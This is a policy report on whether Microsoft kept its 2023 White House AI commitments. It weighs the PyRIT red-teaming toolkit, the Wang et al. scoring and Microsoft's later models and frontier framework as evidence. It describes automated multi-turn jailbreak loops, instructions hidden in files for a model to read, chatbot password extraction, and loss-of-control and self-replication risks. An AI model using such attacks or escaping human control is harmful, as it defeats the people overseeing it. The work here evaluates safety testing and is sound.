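# Microsoft's PyRIT red-teaming toolkit as evidence that it kept its White House AI commitments

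## What did Microsoft promise in July 2023, and what would show that it kept its word?

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is open-source software that Microsoft released in February 2024 to automate parts of red-teaming. Red-teaming means probing an AI system as an adversary would, to find failures before others do. A red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide instructions in a web page that the chatbot will read. Security specialists developed the method to find security flaws in computer systems, and AI companies later adapted it. People judging whether Microsoft kept the AI promises it made to the White House in 2023 have since pointed to PyRIT as evidence, but how good that evidence is depends on what Microsoft promised.

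On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The purpose, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), was to ensure that their AI products are safe before release. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commitment 1 is about red-teaming and commitment 2 is about sharing safety information.

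There is no penalty for breaking any of the eight commitments, and nobody has the job of checking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key design flaw, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies' public promises or to report the results to the public. Within days of the announcement, Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met them (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Without one, outsiders have to work out for themselves what each promise requires and then look for evidence.

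### Commitment 1: red-teaming

In the heading of commitment 1, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" on subjects including misuse, national security and risks to society. A company's own staff do the internal red-teaming, and outside experts do the external red-teaming. The companies promised both, so a strong internal team does not make up for a lack of outsiders.

Below the heading comes a more specific promise. For "all major public releases of new models within scope", the companies would develop a detailed red-teaming regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts". That leaves out minor updates and models that a company uses only in-house. It also calls for people who know the subject of the danger, such as biologists, and not just people who know AI. The regime must give "significant attention" to five areas:

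- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system that makes it easier to develop a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including any capacity to control physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

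The list requires more than testing a chatbot for offensive or discriminatory answers, which would address only the last of its five items.

The companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly in transparency reports. Under Commitment 6, they agreed to publish a report for every significant new release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations they conducted, as far as they can responsibly publish them, and the results of adversarial testing.

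The wording of commitment 1 sets no deadline for the testing. The requirement to test before release comes from the surrounding material. The introduction to the White House document says companies will make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and the announcement, which CNAS reproduced, says they will test them "before their release". A reading that allowed companies to test only after launch would be hard to defend.

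Other gaps are harder to fill. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments don't tie the decision to release a model to the results of red-teaming. The commitments also don't guarantee that outside experts will see the version to be released, rather than an earlier one that changes later in training, and they set no minimum amount of testing. A company could bring in two outsiders for a week, ignore what they found, and still plausibly claim to have kept its commitments.

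Commitment 1 also includes a promise to do research that advances red-teaming as a field and makes AI systems more robust against misuse. A company can keep that promise without testing any particular model, so it should be assessed separately.

### Commitment 2: information sharing

Commitment 2 is softer, since companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards (jailbreaks).

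The only definite step in commitment 2 is to establish or join "a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and future standards on red-teaming. Such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities, emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards. Because the text says "can" rather than "will", a company that joined a forum and worked on standards there would, on a literal reading, meet the commitment even if it never passed on a warning.

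Microsoft took that step five days after the announcement, when it launched the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as Ee and O’Brien recorded. The forum is an industry body for the safe development of the most advanced models.

Wang and colleagues read the commitment more strictly. They divided all eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which cover information sharing: with other companies, with government, through a forum, and through a forum that passes on information about risks. For sharing between companies, they count only information that goes beyond public disclosure. This interpretation is reasonable, because companies have little need for a forum to share what is already public. But it makes the promise difficult to check, because outsiders can see who belongs to a forum but not most of what members tell each other. Wang and colleagues accept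 that a company may lack the authority to reveal this information.

### Which models count

Much of commitment 1 depends on the words "within scope", and the White House published two definitions of them.

Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. As Fist pointed out in the CNAS commentary, this excludes a new system no more capable than GPT-4.

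In September 2023 eight more companies signed, and the wording changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". If Microsoft had trained a model in 2024 that was better than any it had built before but weaker than GPT-4, the September wording would have covered it but the July wording would not.

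The July text is the one that applies to Microsoft, though it is voluntary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called September a "second round" and listed its signatories as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, not Microsoft. Wang and colleagues nevertheless apply one standard to every signatory and score each on its flagship model at the end of 2024, partly because of the September wording. That makes companies easy to compare, but it can hold Microsoft to a promise about a model that the July text doesn't cover.

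The July text that Microsoft agreed to covers fewer models than the September version, but it requires attention to all five risk areas for those models. In September the White House added that companies should attend to these areas "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case".

The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean the frontier in July 2023, in which case every model stronger than GPT-4 is in scope, even if it is ordinary by 2026 standards. Or it could mean the frontier on the day of release, in which case a company that trails its competitors never has a model in scope. The 2023 models named in the text fit the first reading better, though they are only examples. The White House also did not explain how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so whether the detailed promise ever applied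 to it may depend on which reading is used.

### Microsoft's own pledge on outside testers

The White House text left companies free to promise more, and Microsoft made 14 further pledges in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, dated 19 July 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The first is about red-teaming, and what it requires depends on who built the model and how people will use it.

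For the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to the red-teaming results that OpenAI makes available. For high-risk applications, it promised testers "independent of the product teams" that build the applications. Those testers can be Microsoft employees, as long as they work in another part of the company.

The strictest terms apply to "new and highly capable foundation models" that Microsoft might train itself. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers build products on.) Microsoft promised that "one or more independent experts, external to Microsoft" would red-team these models before release. The topics would follow industry best practice and include dangerous capabilities. Microsoft would then share summarised results with "key stakeholders", in a way that suited the safety and security considerations.

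This commitment is firmer than commitment 1 on timing and on who does the testing. An internal red team does not satisfy it, even one independent of the product teams. Unlike commitment 1, it does not compare models with GPT-4, but it also does not define "highly capable". Microsoft came closest to a definition when it argued for licensing such models and said it was targeting the small number that are very advanced or "redefine the frontier". A small or specialised model would probably not qualify.

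The pledge is weaker on disclosure, since Microsoft can choose who the key stakeholders are. Microsoft partly made up for this in its tenth pledge, where it promised to publish documentation for the foundation models it trains, similar to OpenAI's system cards, with summarised red-teaming results. Its thirteenth pledge was to publish an annual transparency report covering its policies and progress more generally. Other pledges concern information exchange and support for testing tools.

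### Whether the promises still stand

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025, but that did not cancel the commitments. The companies had made them three months before Biden signed the order, and Wang and colleagues confirm that they "were not undone". Some signatories became quieter about them. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported in March that Anthropic had taken the 2023 commitments off its site, though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

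The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That has not happened at the federal level. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse in September 2026 and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes a compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, which covers several of the same dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could argue that such a law has begun to replace the 2023 promises, but that argument would not apply to anything Microsoft did or failed to do in 2023 and 2024, before California passed the law.

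A newer White House agreement does not replace the July 2023 commitments for Microsoft either, so the company should still be judged by the text it signed then. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that it includes internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft did not sign. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, a deadline that does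 not apply to Microsoft.

### A checklist for the red-teaming promise

The commitment and the pledge together give five questions to ask about any model that Microsoft has released.

| Question | White House text, July 2023 | Microsoft's own pledge | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model in scope? | More powerful than the industry frontier | New, highly capable, and trained by Microsoft | A named model, with a comparison against its rivals |
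| Did testing come before release? | Yes, from the introduction and announcement | Yes, explicitly | Dates, and the version that the testers used |
| Did outsiders test it? | Internal and external testing, with independent domain experts | At least one independent expert external to Microsoft | The names of outside people or organisations, or a clear description of them |
| Did the testing cover the listed risks? | Significant attention to all five | Dangerous capabilities, in line with best practice | An account of the testing in each area |
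| Did Microsoft disclose something? | Procedures and results, in public reports | Summaries for key stakeholders and in model documentation | A transparency report, or documentation for that model |

The answers have to be about the same model, because testing one model externally and publishing a report on another does not keep the promise. If no Microsoft model was ever in scope, the company has not broken its promise about major releases, but it has not shown that it would keep it.

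Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it. That is a fair defence for confidential exchanges with a government, but a much weaker one for red-teaming, because the companies promised to publish their procedures and, for models in scope, their results. If Microsoft released a model in scope and published nothing about how it was tested, Microsoft would have broken that promise even if it had tested the model privately.

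## What is PyRIT, and what can it do?

PyRIT sends test prompts to an AI system, scores the replies and records both. It can do this thousands of times in a few hours, but a person has to decide which system to test and what to look for. Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024, when its full name ended in "Toolkit" rather than "Tool".

### From Counterfit to PyRIT

In 2021 Microsoft released an earlier red-teaming tool, Counterfit, which automates attacks on older kinds of machine-learning systems, such as those that sort images or spot spam. The Microsoft AI Red Team, the internal group that tests the company's AI products, began testing generative AI in 2022 and found that Counterfit did not meet its needs. Its members wrote one-off scripts instead, adding features as they encountered new systems and risks. Those scripts grew into PyRIT, so the work was under way before Microsoft made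 its commitments to the White House in July 2023.

When it announced the release, Microsoft explained why generative AI needed its own tool. Red teams testing ordinary software look mainly for security failures, but generative systems can also produce biased or inaccurate content, so testers have to look for both at once. Generative systems are also less predictable. An attack on ordinary software usually has the same result each time, but a chatbot may refuse a request and then grant it a minute later, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will keep refusing. The systems also differ widely in design, and some handle images, audio or video as well as text. Microsoft wrote that testing every type of system for every type of harm by hand was "exceedingly tedious and slow".

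Similar tools existed before PyRIT. Microsoft acknowledged earlier work on automated red-teaming, including garak, an open-source scanner that is still one of PyRIT's main alternatives.

### How a test works

At launch PyRIT had five components:

- targets, which are the systems under test, such as a model on Azure or a chatbot inside another application
- datasets, which hold the prompts, or templates for prompts, that say what to probe for
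- a scoring engine, whose scorers judge whether a reply counts as a failure, using either a conventional classifier or a language model
- attack strategies, which determine how PyRIT sends the prompts and whether it follows up on the replies
- memory, which stores the exchanges so that people can analyse them later.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal one customer's details to another. A tester writes this down as the goal and sets the chatbot as the target. A second language model, the attacker, writes an opening prompt, and PyRIT sends it to the chatbot, which refuses. A scorer, which may be a third language model, compares the reply with the goal and marks the attack as failed. PyRIT passes this result to the attacker, which writes a new prompt that takes the refusal into account. The cycle continues until the scorer finds that the chatbot has revealed the details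 or the conversation reaches the tester's limit.

PyRIT can run single-turn or multi-turn tests. In a single-turn test, it sends a prompt, scores the reply and moves on to the next prompt. In a multi-turn test, it follows up on the reply. Single-turn tests take less computing time, so they suit long lists of prompts. Multi-turn tests are more realistic, because a determined attacker does not give up after one refusal. A chatbot could pass every single-turn test in a dataset and still fail in the fifth message of a conversation. If a company says only that it tested a model with PyRIT, outsiders can't tell which kind of test it ran.

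Testers can swap the parts, and Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks. Its current documentation also describes a sixth component, the converter, which changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by rewording it or turning it into a Word document. The target can be something other than a language model. For example, to test whether a model will follow instructions hidden in a file, PyRIT can put the file in a storage account that the model will read later.

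### What Microsoft has reported from using it

Microsoft's best-known evidence for PyRIT is an exercise on one of its Copilot AI assistants. The red team picked one category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies. According to the launch post, this took hours instead of weeks. The post doesn't identify the Copilot or the category, or give the number of prompts that succeeded. The exercise is therefore evidence that PyRIT saves time, but not that it finds more failures than people would, or that the Copilot was safe.

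Gary Lopez Munoz, who created the project, and colleagues gave more detail in *PyRIT* (2024), a paper published that October. They began with a proof of concept on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into giving away a password. The experiment demonstrates the automated cycle well because it is easy to check whether the chatbot has revealed the password, but most of the harms that worry governments are much harder to score.

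The paper also includes a case study from one of the red team's real operations. How much any such operation can show depends partly on how many prompts the team tries. With 70 prompts in one category of harm, for instance, the team would probably find the common failures, but it would have about a 50% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in every hundred prompts.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues also reported that the red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. This is good evidence that the team relies on the tool and that Microsoft did not build it only for show. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, since a count of operations does not show what the team tested or found in each one.

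### Why people still have to check the results

Microsoft has said since the launch that PyRIT "is not a replacement for manual red teaming". It says the tool flags areas where a system seems weak, and a professional then explores them. People also need to probe manually to find blind spots, because PyRIT works from the goals and prompts they give it. A clean result is therefore not evidence that a system is free of dangers nobody thought to include.

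Scorers also make mistakes, and even a fairly good one can produce a misleading list of failures. In another invented example, a red team collects 3,000 replies from a chatbot, of which 60 are real failures. The scorer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable replies.

| | Scorer flags the reply | Scorer passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 54 | 6 | 60 |
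| Acceptable replies | 147 | 2,793 | 2,940 |
| Total | 201 | 2,799 | 3,000 |

The scorer flags 201 replies, but only 54 of them, or 27%, are real failures. A company that published the raw count would report more than three times as many failures as its chatbot had. The scorer also missed six failures, which are harder to find because nobody has a particular reason to read the 2,799 replies it didn't flag. The scorer is still very useful, since it cuts the reading from 3,000 replies to 201, but someone has to read those 201 and should also check a sample of the rest.

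The example also shows why a scorer's accuracy alone can mislead. This scorer is right about 95% of the time. A scorer that passed every reply would find no failures, yet it would be right 98% of the time, because 2,940 of the 3,000 replies are acceptable. Microsoft gives the same warning about accuracy on unbalanced data in its documentation, and also measures precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures (27% in the example).

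In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how its own scorers could err in both directions. For example, harmful content could get past a scorer if it came with disclaimers and polite wording. The team had only anecdotal evidence of this from real red-teaming operations. To measure it, red team members and outside vendors graded hundreds of replies by hand, and the team compared the scorers' results with the human grades. This was sensible, but Microsoft described it more than two years after PyRIT's launch. The company did not report an error rate for the scorer used in the Copilot exercise.

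A wrong verdict also affects the rest of a multi-turn test. If the scorer wrongly marks an attack as successful, PyRIT stops and misses any weakness that later messages would have exposed.

A general-purpose scorer can't make some judgements. It may flag a reply that looks like instructions for making a toxic chemical, but a chemist would have to judge whether they would work. Commitment 1 calls for independent domain experts, and PyRIT can save them time but can't replace them.

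### PyRIT in late 2026

Microsoft still maintains the tool. *PyRIT Assess*, a guide to the software by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. By early December the current release was 1.2.1, according to the package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

Programmers can still write their own tests in Python, but PyRIT now also has a command-line scanner, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* guide describes as the main way to run an assessment. The scanner runs "scenarios", which are repeatable tests that combine attack strategies, datasets and scorers. People who want to probe a system themselves can use a graphical interface called CoPyRIT. PyRIT connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as well as those on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *PyRIT* website lists scenarios for data leakage, psychosocial risks and harmful content.

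PyRIT's set of components has grown too. Microsoft engineer vsriramdas (2026) counted more than 53 datasets, 70 converters and 20 scorers, along with six attack strategies, in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*. The engineer also warns that PyRIT supplies "the building blocks, not the pipeline". Teams that want to block the release of an unsafe product must decide for themselves which tests to run and what result counts as a pass.

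Microsoft has built some of that pipeline into its commercial products. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a service that runs PyRIT's attacks automatically in Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. PyRIT supplies the attack strategies, and Foundry's evaluators judge the replies. The customer gets a scorecard with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. That November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as produce text, and added a version that needs no programming. The service was still in public preview then, and Microsoft still advised having expert teams analyse what the automated tools find.

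PyRIT is weakest at testing AI agents. The fullest outside assessment is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, another security group. Its evaluators rated PyRIT highly for sending prompts, holding long adversarial conversations and logging the results. But they found that it evaluates only the text an agent produces and can't check the agent's actions. If a tester persuades an agent to make an unauthorised payment, PyRIT records the agent's message about the payment, but not whether the money moved. It also can't track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together.

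This is a significant gap in PyRIT as evidence on commitment 1, because one of the commitment's five areas is the effect of connecting a model to other systems and tools. A team could run PyRIT for weeks without covering that area properly.

The Cloud Security Alliance published its assessment in June 2026, before version 1.0.0, and some of its other complaints look out of date. For example, it said PyRIT had few built-in connections beyond Azure and OpenAI, which is not true of the current release. Other complaints are likely to last. PyRIT is hard for beginners, and many established models refuse to write attack prompts, so testers must spend time finding a suitable attacker model.

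Microsoft has filled part of the gap with RAMPART, an open-source framework it released in May 2026. RAMPART runs on top of PyRIT and checks which tools an agent uses and what happens as a result. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes PyRIT as a tool for security researchers to use once a system exists, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers still building it. RAMPART can also run the same test many times and require, say, a safe result in at least 80% of runs, which suits systems whose answers vary.

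### Use outside Microsoft

PyRIT has a following outside Microsoft, although it isn't the most popular tool of its kind. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) put it at about 4,800 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Garak had about 10,000 and Promptfoo, another open-source tool, about 27,000. A star is only a bookmark, but PyRIT's count has more than tripled since July 2024, when Lopez Munoz and colleagues counted 1,500. Rubinlake reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, which overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

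Better evidence comes from people who have contributed to the tool or built on it. The *PyRIT* paper records that by mid-2024 outsiders had contributed code for two attack methods from the research literature. By April 2026 the project had 129 contributors, including Microsoft staff. The data company Databricks included PyRIT among the 14 tools in BlackIce, its red-teaming kit. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper from Dreadnode, a competing security company, calls PyRIT a comprehensive framework and singles out how easy it is to extend. The paper also points out that operators have to configure and run PyRIT themselves, rather than telling an agent in plain language what they want. Dreadnode offers such an agent, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the Cloud Security Alliance also found that PyRIT takes expertise to configure.

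There is less evidence from named companies. Blue Yonder, which makes supply-chain software, says the AI Red Teaming Agent helps it find security risks early. Accenture, which Microsoft quoted at launch, said only that it was "looking into" the service. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions extensive use by "other model developers" but does not name them.

Anyone can download PyRIT and see which attacks it can run, which harms its datasets cover, and how its scorers work. The code contains no record of which attacks Microsoft ran on a given model, whether it ran them before release, or what it did about the failures. Outsiders need a test report on the model to learn those things.

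## Does PyRIT show that Microsoft tested its own models as promised?

The most detailed assessment of the commitments cites PyRIT as evidence twice, once in Microsoft's favour and once against it. Neither inference is strong, and Microsoft's reports on particular models are better evidence.

### How Microsoft scored

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements. They collected each company's main public documents, then searched for more with Perplexity, an AI search engine. They stopped at 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled disagreements.

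The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. This is a respectable result, since two people guessing at random would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions, but about a quarter of the scores still depended on discussion. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3%. That put it fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), and well above the average of 53.3%. (The text of a longer version of the paper gives Microsoft 83.3%, but the individual scores in that version also add up to 73.3%.)

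Microsoft scored 33% on red-teaming, slightly below the average of 35%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 100%, and Google, Meta and Nvidia scored 67%. Red-teaming has only three indicators, so Microsoft's score would have doubled if it had been judged to have met one more. The reasons behind the three judgements therefore matter more than the percentage.

### Internal testing

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft the point for internal red-teaming because it has an AI Red Team that looks for safety and security vulnerabilities in its latest generative models. They cite the post that launched PyRIT, but the point was for the post's description of the team, and Microsoft would have earned it even if it had not released the tool. A company could also publish an excellent red-teaming tool without ever running it on its own models.

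The pass was also fairly generous. Adobe reported internal red-teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but Wang and colleagues failed the company because it was unclear which risks the testers covered. Their reason for passing Microsoft doesn't list any specific risks either.

Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a small language model from December 2024, is better evidence because it describes the results of red-teaming a named model, which the launch post doesn't do. The report earned Microsoft a point under a separate indicator on public reporting. Microsoft could have passed the internal testing indicator with that report alone, without PyRIT.

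In January 2025, just after the cut-off, Microsoft's AI Red Team published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. SC Media reported that one case study examined whether a language model could automate a scam by combining persuasion tactics with speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The team also credited PyRIT with helping it test at greater scale and cover more risks. The publication is good evidence of internal red-teaming in general, but it doesn't show which of Microsoft's own models the team tested, because a product can be a feature or an application built on another company's model.

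### External testing

Microsoft failed on external red-teaming because its 2024 transparency report described building the capacity for such work but didn't make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. PyRIT played no part in this judgement and couldn't have helped, because outsiders' use of the tool on other systems doesn't show who tested Microsoft's.

The failure reflects what Microsoft had published, and there is some evidence that it had done a little external testing. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the year since the announcement, and six replied. Her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), found that companies had made progress on red-teaming. Microsoft's example was its work with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, on the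 risk that people would use Microsoft's image generator to make deepfakes. The article doesn't mention PyRIT, which Microsoft had released five months earlier.

NewsGuard is an outside organisation with relevant expertise, so this is closer to what Microsoft promised than anything in the launch post, but it covers only one type of harm in one type of product. Wang and colleagues could not count it because they excluded press reports.

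The standard for external testing was not very demanding. Nvidia earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, an event for testing models. A clear statement from Microsoft that outsiders had tested one of its models would probably have been enough.

### Coverage of the listed risks

Wang and colleagues also judged that Microsoft failed on coverage of the five risk areas in commitment 1, because PyRIT covers a broad range of risks but not model autonomy and self-replication. Here they treat the tool's contents as a record of what the company tested.

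PyRIT's contents are weak evidence of what Microsoft tested, because its staff can extend the toolkit with unpublished material or test models without it. Even if PyRIT had included a self-replication dataset, that wouldn't have shown that anyone ran it on Phi-4.

A team that relies on PyRIT alone still can't test whether a model can copy itself. For that test, a red team has to give the model access to computers and watch what it does, but PyRIT evaluates only what a system writes.

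The score itself was probably right. According to Wang and colleagues, the Phi-4 report gives results from safety evaluations but none for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This omission is a more direct reason to fail Microsoft on coverage than anything missing from PyRIT. Google and Meta also failed this indicator, which only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, had also raised self-replication when he criticized Microsoft in 2024.

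### Did the promise apply to these models?

Microsoft has a good defence against the 2024 scores because it had not yet released a model covered by the specific promise about major releases. The July wording limits that promise to models beyond the industry frontier, and Phi-4, the flagship that Wang and colleagues scored, was a small model. The general promise of internal and external red-teaming arguably still applied. Because the specific promise didn't cover Phi-4, Microsoft also can't cite its testing of the model as proof that it kept that promise.

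The most powerful models that Microsoft sold at the time came from OpenAI, which tested them. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, for example, describes external red-teaming and evaluations under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues found that the external red-teaming of o1 covered every risk area in the commitment. Microsoft had pledged only to refer customers to OpenAI's results, so it didn't need to repeat all this work.

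Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that, after a joint safety review with OpenAI, it separately evaluates each model "as deployed in a product". This second step matters because a model that can read a company's email and files poses risks that a test of the model alone would miss. The quotation describes the process but gives no results.

OpenAI's testing is a fair answer to the charge that Microsoft sells untested frontier models. But it is mainly evidence that OpenAI kept its own commitment, and it can't cover models that Microsoft trains itself.

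### The models Microsoft now trains

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, launched the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and a successor in spring 2026. In June 2026 it introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. According to the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the company trained the model from scratch, without using the outputs of other companies' models. The model is therefore a much better test of the 2023 promises than Phi-4.

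| Question | Phi-4, December 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model in scope? | Probably not | Yes by the frontier of July 2023, no by that of June 2026 |
| Did testing come before release? | Microsoft reported a red-teaming exercise | Yes, according to Microsoft AI |
| Did outsiders test it? | Unclear from what Microsoft published in 2024 | Microsoft AI reports independent red-teaming, but the pledge requires someone external |
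| Did the testing cover the listed risks? | No published results on chemical or biological risks | Company policy covers weapons and cyber risks, but has no thresholds for loss of control |
| Did Microsoft disclose something? | Yes, in the technical report | Yes, in the technical report |

#### Scope

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It is clearly more capable than GPT-4 was in July 2023. But Microsoft AI compares it with models of similar size and describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the most powerful model available in June 2026. So whether the July text covers MAI-Thinking-1 depends on whether "current" means July 2023 or June 2026.

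Microsoft's own pledge is easier to apply because it concerns new and highly capable models that Microsoft trains. MAI-Thinking-1 is new, and the company presents it as one of the strongest in its class. Microsoft could reply that it aimed the pledge at models that redefine the frontier. It could also point out that commitment 1 covers "major public releases", while Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists the model as available only in a private preview, by request. Both readings are fair, but they would mean that the promise requires very little of Microsoft.

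#### Timing

Microsoft AI says it red-teamed the model continuously during development to find and fix vulnerabilities before release. For Phi-4, the evidence for when testing took place comes more from general policy. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes pre-deployment review and red-teaming as part of a consistent approach to the company's releases.

Since February 2025 Microsoft has also had a policy for its most advanced models. The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), requires checks during and after the first phase of training, after later training, and before deployment. These checks use benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as early signs of danger. Only models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing. Microsoft can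 therefore follow this policy without running its most demanding tests on every new model.

#### Outside testers

The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 has a short chapter on red-teaming, with separate sections on internal and independent work. This is a clear advance on 2024, when Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether outsiders had tested any Microsoft model. But in its 2023 pledges, Microsoft used "independent" to describe testers who could be its own employees, so the word may not mean external here.

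There is strong evidence that Microsoft now uses outside testers in general. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company worked over the past year with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These are the kinds of domain experts that commitment 1 calls for. But the passage gives totals for Microsoft's "AI technologies" without matching testers to models, so it doesn't show whether any of these experts tested MAI-Thinking-1 before release.

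Microsoft's agreements with governments have the same problem. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with the US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute in May, a month before MAI-Thinking-1. In the US, the partners will develop better methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. Microsoft says the agreements also let government evaluators examine its models and systems. That permission is valuable, but it doesn't show that any testing took place.

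In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, a network that includes 18 universities on six continents. Microsoft said that finding many of the most serious failures requires expertise or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". That is a good reason not to treat PyRIT, or the team that built it, as a substitute for outside testers. The alliance launched too late to have tested MAI-Thinking-1 before the model's introduction in June.

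The *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker on external red-teaming than the 2023 pledge. Microsoft says it engages qualified third parties in ways that suit a model's risks. Sometimes they get access to the model, and sometimes they review tests that Microsoft has already run. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it isn't external red-teaming, because the outsiders don't try to break the model themselves.

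#### Risk areas

The framework tracks five dangerous capabilities:

- helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping people to carry out serious cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

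The first two match commitment 1 well. Microsoft defines low, medium, high and critical risk. For example, a model poses a high risk if it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known biological weapon. Microsoft deals with bias and discrimination through its broader governance programme.

Self-replication remains the weakest area. The thresholds for autonomy concern the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, and the framework doesn't mention self-replication by name. The nearest category is loss of control, since a model that could copy itself would be harder to shut down. Microsoft added that category only in February 2026, more than two and a half years after promising to give self-replication "significant attention", and said it was still researching how to test for loss of control and what level of risk to accept.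 The framework's treatment of self-replication is much better evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion about coverage than the list of risks in PyRIT.

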